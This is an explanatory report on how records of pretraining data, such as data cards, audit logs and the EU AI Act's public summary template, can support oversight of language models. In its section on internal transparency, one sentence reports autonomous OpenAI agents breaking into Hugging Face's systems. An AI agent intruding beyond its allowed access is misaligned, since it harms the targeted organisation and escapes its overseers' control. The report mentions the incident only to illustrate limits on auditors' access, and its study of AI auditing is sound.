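# Pretraining data records as a tool for overseeing AI models

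## What is a record of a pretraining corpus, and what is it meant to reveal?

Large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire most of their knowledge in a stage called pretraining. The developer gathers a large body of text, the corpus, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from those before it, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to improve the predictions. After trillions of tokens, the model has learned grammar, facts, programming languages and many things nobody intended to teach it. Post-training, a set of shorter stages, then turns the model into an assistant or an agent.

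A data record is any documentation of the corpus, from a one-page public summary to a confidential log of every file. It mainly covers provenance, meaning where the data came from and what the developer did to it before training. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's parameters do not link back to its training data by default, so someone who has only the finished model has no list of its sources. Writers want to know whether their books are in the corpus, privacy regulators want to know whether it contains personal data, and safety evaluators want to know whether it could have taught the model anything dangerous. They depend on the developer for most of this information.

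### From a crawl to a corpus

The possible contents of a record depend on what happens to the data, and the steps are easiest to follow in a model whose makers published nearly everything. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model from the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory.

They began with 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and added 238 million PDFs that their own crawler had collected, mainly from academic sites. The crawler identified itself, obeyed robots.txt (the file where a site's owner lists pages that crawlers should not visit) and did not bypass paywalls. Other developers also license archives, pay people to write text, or generate it with another model. A record of this step could list the sites and archives, the dates, the crawler and how it handled opt-outs, and the licence for anything the developer bought.

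Next a program extracts the readable text from each page and discards menus, advertisements and formatting code. The choice of program changes the corpus substantially. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran the same crawled pages through three popular extractors and then applied the same filters. Of the pages that passed the filters with at least one extractor, only 39 per cent passed with more than one. The resulting models scored about equally on standard language benchmarks, but on questions about tables, a model trained partly on table-rich pages from one extractor averaged 11.9, against 3.7 and 1.6 with the other two. A record that gives the crawl and the filters but not the extractor therefore omits a choice that can affect both the corpus and the model's abilities.

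Filtering removes documents by rule or by classifier. For Olmo 3, the rules removed spam and adult sites, pages of extreme length, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English, which cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.8 billion. Some filters reflect a judgement about privacy or safety. Ettinger and colleagues had a language model look for sensitive personal information in the PDFs, then decided by type of document: an author's employer may stay in a conference paper but not in a bank statement. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a developer's account of a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, mentions a filter model that detects "policy-prohibited data". An overseer would also want to know which categories the filter covers, its threshold, how much it removed and how much it probably missed.

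Crawls also collect the same text many times. Exact copies made up 67 per cent of what remained of the Olmo 3 web data. After the team removed those, then near-copies, then long passages repeated across documents, 9.7 billion documents were left, less than 4 per cent of the original crawl. The entry "Common Crawl" in a list of sources describes the material before any of this processing. A record could also give the method used to match duplicates and its threshold, because a corpus with no exact duplicates can still contain hundreds of lightly edited copies of one news story.

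### Stored text and training text

Once the pool is cleaned, the developer has to decide how heavily to sample each part of it. These proportions, called the mixture, often differ from each part's share of the stored data.

Suppose a corpus holds 900 billion tokens of web text, 50 billion of books and 50 billion of code, and a training run of 2 trillion tokens draws 60 per cent of them from the web text, 25 per cent from the books and 15 per cent from the code. The average number of passes over a source is the number of tokens drawn from it divided by its stored size. The run draws 500 billion tokens from the 50 billion tokens of books, so it passes over them 10 times on average.

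| Source | Stored tokens | Share of corpus | Share of run | Tokens in the run | Average passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 900 billion | 90% | 60% | 1,200 billion | 1.3 |
| Books | 50 billion | 5% | 25% | 500 billion | 10 |
| Code | 50 billion | 5% | 15% | 300 billion | 6 |

Books make up a twentieth of the stored corpus but a quarter of the training text, because the developer repeats them ten times on average. A list of sources would not show this repetition, even if it gave the size of each source. Another developer could publish the same list for the same corpus and use the books only once. The difference matters to copyright holders as well as engineers, because repetition makes a model more likely to memorise a passage closely enough to reproduce it. Some books are also repeated more often than the figure for books shows, because copies of them appear on websites in the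 crawl.

In real mixtures, the amount of data stored also differs from the amount trained on, though less sharply. Ettinger and colleagues stored 137 billion tokens of code and trained on 409 billion; for mathematical web pages the figures were 34 billion and 152 billion. They chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures, fitting a statistical model to predict test performance, and picking the mixture with the best prediction. They avoided repeating any part of the pool more than about four to seven times, because returns fall quickly after that, so the ten passes in the example would have exceeded their limit. Within web text, they also repeated the best pages more than the rest. In one curve they plot, the top 5 per cent by quality score appears seven times and the bottom 40 per cent does not appear at all. *Loop the Loopies!* (2026) reports a simpler scheme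 of four passes over about 570 billion tokens. Stored sizes are a good guide to the training mixture only when a developer samples in proportion to them.

### The final phase and post-training

Many developers finish with a shorter phase on selected data, called midtraining or annealing. Mo, Shi and colleagues report in *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) that it is widely used for state-of-the-art systems. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines midtraining loosely as any phase between pretraining and fine-tuning, typically on more specialised data, shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

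Small datasets can have a large effect on a model. Midtraining for Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, under 2 per cent of the pretraining total, and about a fifth of them were synthetic mathematics. To make one of the midtraining datasets, the team had a model write 100 problems similar to each of the 7,500 in the training portion of MATH, a standard benchmark. The dataset contained 1.14 billion tokens, about 0.02 per cent of the base model's training data. In a trial run where it supplied half the tokens, it raised the score on MATH by 13.2 points. The trial gave the dataset far more weight than the final mix did, but its share would round to zero in a summary organised by volume.

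So a record of this phase should give its mixture separately, along with the origin of the synthetic text and the abilities the developer was aiming for. Readers need to know those abilities to interpret the word "quality", which developers use freely. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models* (2026) defines it relative to a target, calling an example high-quality when using training budget on it improves the target objective from the model's current state.

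Post-training then uses much smaller and more deliberately chosen datasets. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 learned from example answers, then from pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, in which it attempted problems and was rewarded for success. A record could note who or what wrote the examples, on what terms, and which behaviours they were meant to teach. But pretraining and post-training are not sharply separated. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instructions and worked reasoning into midtraining, so a record of "pretraining data" has to state where the developer drew the line.

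### Levels of disclosure

Few developers publish anything like this much. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, divide disclosure into five levels according to what the developer hands over:

- A dataset description (level 1a) covers the content and construction of the corpus: its size, sources and processing, and whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.
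- A supply-chain description (1b) covers how the developer obtained the data: collection, consent, licences, vendors, and the pay of the people who wrote or labelled them.
- Membership access (2a) lets someone submit a document and learn whether the corpus contains it.
- Subset access (2b) opens part of the data, or a sample.
- Full access (2c) opens the whole dataset for at least one part of training or testing.

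Data cards, the structured forms that many developers fill in, belong to the first two levels. At the other extreme, *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) released the entire pretraining dataset of a small model, with tools for replaying any step of its training.

Shen and colleagues then ask which level each purpose requires at a minimum. Their answers, condensed:

| Purpose | What someone wants to establish | Lowest level that serves it |
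|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Whether the corpus contains personal data | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions |
| Privacy | Whether it contains one's own name or likeness | Membership access |
| Data quality | Whether the developer used diverse sources and cleaned them | Dataset and supply-chain descriptions |
| Data quality | Whether the data represent a population | Subset or full access |
| Copyright | Whether the developer complied with licences and terms of use | Supply-chain description |
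| Copyright | Whether a particular work is protected from use | Membership access |
| Valid evaluations | Whether the developer kept test questions out of training | Dataset description |
| Valid evaluations | Whether particular test questions are in the corpus | Membership access |
| Labour conditions | Whether data workers had fair pay and worked freely | Supply-chain description |

Descriptions can answer questions about a developer's general practice. Anyone asking about a particular person, book or test question needs an answer from the data, and Shen and colleagues found no policy that requires membership access. Even a yes-or-no answer depends on what counts as a match, because a search for exact wording will miss a paraphrase or a translation. The rows where a description is enough somewhat overstate what it can reveal, because they depend on the description being true, which outsiders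 can rarely confirm.

In the same paper, Shen and colleagues write that a representative dataset is "neither sufficient nor necessary" for an unbiased model, since a developer can give some examples more weight or change the training algorithm. So while a good enough record could settle whether a novel is in the corpus, it can provide at most evidence about bias, which is a property of the model.

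Their table has no row for dangerous capabilities, which are also facts about the model. In *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) suggest disclosures that would provide something close to one. At a minimum, a developer could tell outside evaluators which topics and sites it excluded and which dual-use topics (those with both legitimate and harmful applications) it kept. A fuller disclosure would add the proportion of dual-use material and an estimate of how much got past the filters. The fullest would include a quantitative breakdown of the corpus, the curation methods and controlled querying of the data. Evaluators could use this information to infer what a model may have learned and decide what to test, but they would still have to run the tests.

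### Internal transparency

Those tests depend on another kind of access, internal transparency, which covers a model's weights and internal activity, its training process, and the developer's own evidence about the model. The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four kinds. An auditor with black-box access can only submit inputs and study outputs. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's internal workings. White-box access reveals all of them, including the weights and the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it works), and lets the auditor train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers information about development and deployment, such as code, documentation, internal test results and training data.

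Full internal transparency combines white-box and outside-the-box access, so a detailed confidential data record is a modest part of it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists nearly forty kinds of information that a company might open to auditors, from gradients to board minutes, and groups training-data summaries with system prompts and architectural details in a single entry. In the scheme of Casper and colleagues, the two kinds of access also serve different purposes. An auditor needs outside-the-box access to evaluate the data, and needs the weights to fine-tune the model to bring out dormant abilities.

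A record of the training data might appeal as a substitute for access to the model itself, because companies resist opening their models, citing trade secrets and privacy, and the access they do grant can be limited. After autonomous OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. They worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) recounts the case and tests whether auditors can trade one resource for another. In its experiments, extra queries and computing power improved estimates of unfairness more than model access did, but access to the model's internals was decisive for catching a developer who passes off a response to one input as the response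 to another. The paper suggests studying documentation as a further resource in this way, but does not measure how useful it is.

It remains unclear how far records can substitute for access to the model. A record could replace internal transparency only if the facts about a corpus determined the facts about the model so closely that an auditor would not need to examine the model. A record that supplements internal transparency only has to help auditors choose their tests and trace a fault to its source. When overseers investigate copyright, privacy or labour conditions, their questions are about the corpus and its history, so a record could be enough to answer them and still be of little use for judging whether a model is safe.

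## What do data cards contain, and how fully do developers complete them?

The standard forms for documenting training data are older than most of the corpora they now describe. Researchers proposed three of the four best-known forms in 2018, when a typical training set was a collection of photographs or reviews assembled for a purpose. Their main concern was bias. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) cites commercial systems that classified the gender of lighter-skinned men almost perfectly but got it wrong for up to a third of darker-skinned women. If the training data caused such errors, users of the data needed a way to find out before they built on it.

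### Four formats

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman designed data statements (2018) for language datasets. A data statement explains why the creators chose the texts, which variety of the language they are in, who spoke or wrote them and in what situation, and who annotated them. If every speaker was a young American, a reader can guess where a system trained on the data will struggle.

The Dataset Nutrition Label, which Sarah Holland and colleagues proposed in the same year, imitates the nutrition panel on a food packet. It combines a description of the dataset with statistics computed from the data, such as the distribution of each variable and the correlations between variables. It suits datasets of numbers in tables better than datasets of text.

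Datasheets for datasets are named after the sheets that come with every electronic component and list its operating characteristics and test results. Gebru and colleagues wrote questions for each stage of a dataset's life: why the creators made it and who paid for it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled it, which uses it suits, how they distribute it, and who maintains it. The questions about contents cover how many items there are, whether they are a sample of a larger set, what errors and duplicates remain, and whether a reader could identify individual people. The questions about collection cover whether those people knew about it, consented, and could later withdraw their consent.

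Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. They also want creators to read the questions before collecting any data, because thinking about the answers may change what they do. For the same reason, they oppose automating the process. *Using Large Language Models to Enrich the Documentation of Datasets* (2024) tries to automate parts of it, taking datasheets as its baseline and using language models to extract the purposes, contents and collection methods that a dataset's authors have stated.

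Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues at Google introduced Data Cards in 2022 for readers including product managers and policy staff as well as engineers. The cards organize questions by level of detail, from general ones that anyone can follow to detailed ones for specialists.

All four formats depend on what the creators choose to write. Gebru and colleagues, who invented datasheets, write that they are not for tracking provenance or versions and are not "intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition", so an auditor who treats a datasheet as evidence is using it for a purpose its inventors ruled out.

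### From a dataset to a crawl

Gebru and colleagues illustrated their questions with two datasets, one of face photographs and one of film reviews. The creators of such a dataset can look through it and usually know where each item came from. Nobody has read the billions of web documents in a corpus like Olmo 3's, so its developer has to answer most questions about its contents using programs such as language detectors and topic classifiers, which make errors. Some of the questions barely apply. A developer can't clearly say whether the corpus is a representative sample, because there is no inventory of the web to compare it with. On consent, a developer can usually report only how its crawler treated opt-outs.

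A datasheet also describes a single dataset, while a pretraining corpus combines many. A developer could attach an accurate datasheet to every source and still not disclose how much of each source went into the corpus.

The formats are also designed for cooperative readers, which I suspect is a bigger problem than any of the more technical ones above. Gebru and colleagues wrote mainly for people who create or use datasets, both of whom benefit from candour. A company that keeps its corpus private has no outside users to help, and the people most interested in its datasheet may include some who want to sue the company.

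A candid description of a dataset can still omit much of what it contains, as researchers found with C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus. Google researchers built C4 from a single 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl and published their method. They kept pages that a language detector classed as English, removed duplicates, kept only lines that ended in punctuation, and dropped any page containing a word from a public list of obscenities. Jesse Dodge and colleagues examined the resulting text in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021). They found a significant amount of text from sources that readers of the published method would have had no reason to expect, such as patents and US military websites, and some of the text was machine-translated. They also found questions from benchmarks, the standard tests of language models, so a model trained on C4 could have been trained on some of the questions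 later used to test it.

Dodge and colleagues also examined the discarded text and found that the list of obscenities had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. The rule didn't mention any group, but it removed every page that contained even one listed word, and some of those words are common in harmless writing about sexuality.

The published recipe was accurate, but reading it would not have revealed any of these findings. Dodge and colleagues needed the data itself, and for the last finding they needed the data that the filters had removed. One of the questions in a datasheet is whether the creators kept the raw data. This matters for a web corpus because no one can check what the filters did without it.

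### What companies disclose

Developers fill in these forms voluntarily, except for the summary template that the EU now requires for general-purpose AI models. The broadest measure of what companies choose to publish is an annual index of 100 yes-or-no indicators. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on their flagship models. Twelve indicators cover how the company acquired its data, and five cover the data's properties: size, languages, subject areas, whether an outsider has access, and whether an outsider could assemble the same data. Companies averaged 31 per cent on acquisition and 15 per cent on properties, the lowest average of any area in the index.

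| Company | Data acquisition | Data properties |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | 0% | 0% |

AI21 Labs was unusual in that it explained almost everything about how it obtained its data but did not adequately disclose anything about what the data contain. Its disclosures would therefore be useful to a labour or licensing inquiry but of little use to a safety evaluator. No company, including IBM, adequately disclosed how much its training data overlap with the tests on which it reports results.

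Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from being open about data. They add that this cannot explain why scores differ so much, since IBM earned every point and other companies earned none under broadly the same conditions. Even a full score like IBM's does not require full disclosure. The indicators cover only the five largest sources of each kind, and a company can usually earn the point by stating that a contract forbids it to answer.

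The average total score across all 100 indicators fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. I would not read much into the size of that drop, because the team rewrote the index between the two editions. Only nine indicators are unchanged, 55 are new, and the team deliberately made several stricter. Participation is easier to compare. The project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), still lists the December 2025 edition as current and reports that 30 per cent of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 per cent the year before. One company that declined told the team it was too busy.

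Download data also suggest a decline. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the download history of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. The share of downloads going to models whose developers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3 per cent in 2022 to 39 per cent in 2025. This share can fall without any developer becoming more secretive, if users move from older research models to newer commercial ones. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the data recipe called for by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source.

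### What changes from one release to the next

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) traces whether a particular fact about a corpus is still reported from one model to its successor, which an index of companies cannot show. It applies 24 indicators from the 2025 index to 41 entries from 17 model families, counting only information about pretraining. Each entry is a model or a group of models documented together. All the entries have downloadable weights, so the closed models of OpenAI and Anthropic are not included.

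The mean score was 8.90 out of 24. Entries that came with weights but little else averaged 5.19. Those that also came with training code and either substantial access to the data or enough information to rebuild it averaged 16.07. The highest score in the first group was 10, and the lowest in the second was 14. Part of this gap is built into the method, because models earn points for releasing the same code and data that place them in the second group.

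The totals also overstate disclosure about data, because eight of the 24 indicators concern computing power, training methods and parent models. Islam and Zaman's published counts give averages of about 2.4 for the open-weight entries and 10.7 for the reproducible ones on the 16 indicators that concern data.

Developers stated how much data went into the model in 37 of the 41 entries, but only five of those 37 also met the test for languages or the test for subject areas. Three entries, Olmo 3 and two versions of a model called K2, met the subject-area test, which requires the proportions of news, code, social media and so on. A safety evaluator would learn far more from those proportions than from a token count.

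No entry met the strict criterion for overlap with evaluation data, which requires a developer to report the overlap for every capability test on which it gives results. Meta searched the Llama 3.1 corpus for eight-token sequences from key benchmarks and published results for many of them, but still scored zero because some were missing. No entry passed on outside access to the data either, even though anyone can download several of these corpora. This is probably because the indicator requires the developer to name an independent party with access.

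Across 24 pairs of successive releases, scores fell in 11, rose in six and stayed the same in seven. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 to 3 over six releases. Scores for individual items can also change when the total doesn't. Olmo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but Olmo 3 gained points for its crawler, subject areas and hardware, and lost them for computing power, the provider of that power and parent models.

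Meta's Llama models show most clearly what an overseer can lose while a score recovers:

| Model | Total (of 24) | Acquisition (of 7) | Processing (of 3) | What Meta published about the make-up of the corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | 10 | 2 | 3 | Seven sources and their shares: Common Crawl 67%, C4 15%, GitHub, Wikipedia and books 4.5% each, arXiv 2.5%, Stack Exchange 2% |
| Llama 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 | A new mix of publicly available sources |
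| Llama 3.1 | 8 | 0 | 3 | Four categories: general knowledge 50%, mathematics and reasoning 25%, code 17%, multilingual text 8% |

With Llama 3.1, Meta again explained how it had cleaned and filtered the text, which restored all three processing points, but it still did not name the sources. The categories it gave remain useful for predicting the model's abilities, since a model trained on a corpus that is 17 per cent code will probably write code competently. But outsiders cannot download and inspect "general knowledge" as they can C4, which made up 15 per cent of the Llama 1 mixture. Whatever Dodge and colleagues discovered about C4 therefore bears directly on Llama 1, and anyone with the disk space can investigate further.

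The audit cannot establish why developers stopped naming their data sources, and Islam and Zaman do not guess. One possibility is that describing filtering in detail lets developers show good engineering at little legal risk, while naming a source can give a rights holder grounds to sue. That would fit what Wan and colleagues suggest about lawsuits.

I trust the Llama comparison more than the overall count of rises and falls. Nearly all of the 41 entries needed a technical report to be included, which probably favours better-documented models. ChatGPT did the first round of coding. Both authors then checked every decision, but the second worked from existing records, so there is no independent estimate of the error rate. Each indicator is scored all or nothing, so a nearly complete answer gets the same zero as no answer. Older models also had more time to accumulate documentation before the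 audit.

The most important caveat is that a new model lost the point if its developer reused an old filtering procedure without saying so, even if the old report was still online. Some of the 38 losses that Islam and Zaman counted may therefore be lapses in cross-referencing. Either way, an outsider cannot tell whether the old description still holds.

### Logs instead of narratives

Islam and Zaman recommend that developers state with each release which earlier descriptions still apply, which have changed, and where the evidence is. With a narrative card, someone has to work this out again for every version. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping an audit trail as the work happens, meaning a chronological record of events and decisions that nobody can alter later without leaving a trace. The paper describes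 cards as snapshots, usually compiled by hand from internal notes at release.

For pretraining, the log would cover the source, collection method and licence of each part of the corpus, the rules for filtering and deduplication, and the exact version of the dataset used in training. Ojewale and colleagues also want it to include human decisions, such as who approved the training run and who granted an exception for a particular source. Engineers already log much of the technical detail for their own use, but often record these decisions only in email threads.

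*Transparency-First Medical Language Models* (Imanov, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2026) specifies the minimum fields for each type of event in building a clinical model. An entry for data extraction, for example, needs the source system, the query, the time, the filters and a hash of the output. A hash is a short code computed from a file that changes if the file changes. The invented entry below describes one filtering step in a web corpus, using similar fields and the approvals that Ojewale and colleagues ask for.

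```json
{
  "entry": 412,
  "event": "filtering",
  "time": "2026-03-14T09:20:00Z",
  "source": "Common Crawl, 24 snapshots, 2024-2025",
  "input": {"dataset": "web-en-v6", "hash": "9c41e7..."},
  "method": "hazard classifier 2.3, code version b71e09d",
  "threshold": 0.80,
  "documents_in": 4200000000,
  "documents_removed": 6300000,
  "output": {"dataset": "web-en-v7", "hash": "2fd80a..."},
  "exception": "medical journals exempt",
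  "approved_by": "head of pretraining data",
  "previous_entry_hash": "e05a3c..."
}
```

On a typical card, this event might appear only as "we filtered the data for harmful content". From this log entry, an evaluator can see that the filter removed about 0.15 per cent of documents, that its threshold was 0.80, and that somebody exempted medical journals. The exemption may be the most useful fact for an evaluator testing for knowledge of dangerous biology. The input hash for this step should match the output hash of the previous step, so an auditor can follow the data from the crawl to the training run. An auditor who later gains access to the files can also use the hashes to confirm that they are the ones in the log. Each entry also contains the hash of the previous entry, so a later edit to one entry breaks the chain at that point.

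A format like this would remove much of the ambiguity in the Islam and Zaman audit. If two releases cite the same dataset version, the old description still applies; otherwise, a program can list the differences. Imanov and colleagues would also have a team measure how complete its documentation is at every version and hold back a release if completeness drops. They point out that a team can share the log without the data, which in their field protects patients. For a web corpus, it would let a regulator inspect the whole pipeline without receiving a copy of the copyrighted text.

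No one has tested any of this at anything near the scale of a frontier model. Imanov and colleagues demonstrated their format on 498,000 synthetic clinical notes and a model with about 100 million parameters. Companies that will not name their five largest sources are also unlikely to publish their filter thresholds, so the log would probably go to regulators or auditors in confidence. The hash chain protects only against later tampering. A developer could still record something false in the first place, and an auditor would need cryptographic proof of the log's accuracy or some other outside check to catch it.

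Even a truthful log would not show whose pages a filter removed, which is also the main weakness of the C4 recipe. An audit trail for C4 would have accurately recorded the list of obscenities used to filter pages, the number of pages removed and who approved the list, but someone would still have had to read the removed pages to learn whose they were.

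## What does the EU require developers to publish about training data, and what have they published?

Developers choose whether to publish data cards and technical reports, and what to leave out of them. They have less choice in the European Union. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has required anyone who places a new general-purpose AI model on the EU market to publish a summary of its training data. Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can perform a wide range of tasks, so the large language models behind ChatGPT and Claude qualify. The article that requires this summary also requires most developers to keep a confidential file and give it to regulators on request. Most of what a safety evaluator would want belongs in the confidential file.

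### The public summary and the confidential file

The first paragraph of Article 53 sets out both duties, and the European Commission's *Article 53* page has the current wording. Point (d) requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content, using a template from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. Point (a) requires them to maintain technical documentation of the model, including its training, testing and evaluation results, and to provide it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Officials who receive this documentation must keep it confidential.

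The minimum contents of the file are in an annex to the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI*, a copy of the official text on a website run by a non-profit that works on AI risk, has a single point about data. It covers much more of the pipeline than the public summary does:

| | Public summary | Confidential file |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone | The AI Office and national authorities, on request |
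| Sources | Names of large public datasets and of the main websites the developer crawled; general descriptions of most other sources | Type and provenance of the data |
| Selection | General approach, where the developer used only part of a large public dataset | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Filtering | Measures against illegal content, and measures to respect copyright opt-outs | Curation methods, including cleaning and filtering; checks for unsuitable sources and for bias |
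| Quantities | One of three size bands for each kind of data | Number of data points, their scope and main characteristics |
| Mixture | Not required | Not mentioned by name |
| Open-source models | Required | Required only for models with systemic risk |

Annex XI gives little detail. It has no thresholds and no form to fill in, and developers need only provide the information "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model". One developer could therefore describe its curation methods in a paragraph, while another could hand over a complete log of its filters. The point about data does not list the data mixture, but a regulator could argue that the mixture falls under a neighbouring point, which covers the "key design choices" in training.

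The annex has a second list for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models, which could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must also provide details of evaluations, adversarial testing and system architecture, but the list adds nothing about training data. Any requirement for more detail about a frontier model's corpus would have to come from the general phrase about size and risk.

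Developers who release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence still have to publish the summary, but they do not have to keep the confidential technical file unless the model has systemic risk. For many open models, the summary is therefore the only record of the training data that Article 53 requires, and a regulator who doubts it has no technical file to compare it with.

Companies that build products on someone else's model get a third document. The European Commission's *Annex 12* requires it to include the type and provenance of the data and the curation methods. The list omits the number of data points and the method of selection, both of which regulators can request.

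### The template, field by field

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains seven pages of explanation and a six-page form. The Commission wrote it after a consultation that received more than 430 responses. A completed form covers all stages of training, from pretraining to post-training, without separating them.

**General information.** The developer identifies itself, the model, and any existing model that it modified. It then ticks each kind of data it used and chooses a size band:

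| Kind of data | Lowest band | Middle band | Highest band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Under 1 billion tokens | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens | Over 10 trillion tokens |
| Images | Under 1 million | 1 million to 1 billion | Over 1 billion |
| Audio | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |
| Video | Under 10,000 hours | 10,000 to 1 million hours | Over 1 million hours |

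The largest corpus in the middle band for text can be ten thousand times the size of the smallest. The developer measures the data after processing and before training, so the band reflects the amount of stored text, regardless of how many times the model trains on it. This part of the form also covers the types of content (such as fiction, press articles and source code), the languages, and the month when the developer last collected data.

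**Public datasets** are collections that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free of charge, including snapshots of Common Crawl. The developer must name and link to each large one, meaning any that exceeds 3 per cent of all the public data of the same kind used in training, so no developer has to name more than 33 public text datasets. The developer need only describe the rest in general terms.

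Developers may not split a dataset to get under the threshold. This rule matters for Common Crawl. The Olmo 3 team used 104 of its snapshots, and if each counted as a separate dataset, the average one would make up less than 1 per cent of the public text, and the developer might not have to name Common Crawl.

**Private datasets.** A developer that licensed data from rights holders ticks "yes" and selects the kinds of data involved. It does not have to name the publishers or archives, or say how much data it licensed. For private data from other third parties, such as data brokers, the developer must name the main datasets only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise it describes their general nature and languages.

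For crawled data, the developer names its crawlers and gives their purposes, the dates of collection and the types of website they visited. It also describes how the crawlers treated paywalls and robots.txt, and lists the top 10 per cent of all the domains it scraped, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies can list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. MLex's *EU’s core data-disclosure requirement for AI models sparks confusion* identifies the scope of this list as the unclear part of the template.

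The list of domains covers only pages that the developer crawled itself or had someone crawl on its behalf. Web text from Common Crawl is reported under public datasets, which require only a name and a link, so a developer that takes all its web text from there does not have to name any websites. The makers of Olmo 3 would have to list domains only for the PDFs that they crawled themselves.

Even a full list would tell an author fairly little, because it gives only domains such as "example.com" and not the pages used. A blog on a hosting platform would appear only under the platform's name. For unlisted domains, the European Commission recommends that developers tell rights holders on request whether they scraped a particular site, but this is voluntary. Such answers would be a weak form of the membership access that Shen and colleagues describe, since they cover whole sites rather than individual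 documents.

**User data.** The developer answers yes or no to whether it trained on people's conversations with its models and whether it trained on data from its other products. If it used data from other products, it describes those products in general terms. It does not have to estimate how much user data it used.

**Synthetic data.** The developer must name any commercially available model whose output it trained on and link to that model's summary. If it used an unreleased model, it may also have to describe that model's training data, so that it can't avoid disclosing a source by passing it through a private model first. The small dataset that raised Olmo 3's mathematics score so much would come under this heading. The developer would have to name the model that wrote the problems, but would not have to say that they were mathematics problems or that they imitated a benchmark.

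**Other sources.** A free description covers everything else, including books that the developer scanned and feedback that it paid people to write.

The part on processing has two sections. In the first, the developer explains how it identified and respected copyright opt-outs. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets developers copy works they have lawful access to unless the owner has opted out. In a July 2026 reply to Parliament, the European Commission (2026) noted that the Court of Justice had yet to rule on how to interpret the exception. The second section covers the removal of illegal content, and a general description of the measures is enough.

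### What the template leaves out

The biggest omission is the exact proportions in which developers combined their sources, which the European Commission says in its explanatory notice they do not have to reveal. The invented trillion-token corpus used earlier, with 900 billion tokens of web text, 50 billion of books and 50 billion of code, shows how much this matters. Suppose the web text came from Common Crawl, the code from a public dataset, and the books from publishers under licence.

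The developer would tick "text" and the middle size band. It would name Common Crawl and the code dataset, which makes up just over 5 per cent of the public data. For the books, it would tick a box to confirm that it had licensed some text. The completed form would not name a website, a publisher or a book. It also would not show that the developer had trained on the books ten times on average, so they made up a quarter of the training text. A developer that used every book once could submit the same form.

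The required fields also don't cover filtering for safety. The field on illegal content covers material such as child sexual abuse images and terrorist propaganda, and the European Commission excludes "data selection practices" from it. Scientific papers about how a virus spreads are legal, so a developer doesn't have to disclose whether it kept them all or removed thousands to limit what a model learns about dangerous biology. It can report the removal only in optional comments. The summary therefore lacks even the list of excluded and retained topics that Charnock and colleagues treat as the minimum for outside evaluators.

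The confidential file should contain some of this, because Annex XI mentions filtering without limiting it to illegal material. A regulator could cite that mention to request a hazard filter's thresholds and removal rates, though it is less clear what happens if the developer replies with only one sentence.

The form also has no field for the program that extracted the text, the deduplication method, or the overlap between training data and benchmark questions. It combines all stages of training, so it does not describe midtraining separately.

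The Commission defends the level of detail as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. It varied the requirements by type of source to protect confidential information about the sources and about "the precise manner in which providers curate the data and train their models". Developers disclose the most about public datasets, which anyone could download. They disclose little about licensed data, on the grounds that the rights holders signed the contracts and already know. This makes sense for copyright, but it leaves the public with the least information about data that only the developer has seen. For example, a safety evaluator may be unable to learn from these disclosures whether a model was trained on a licensed archive of chemistry journals, even though the publisher knows.

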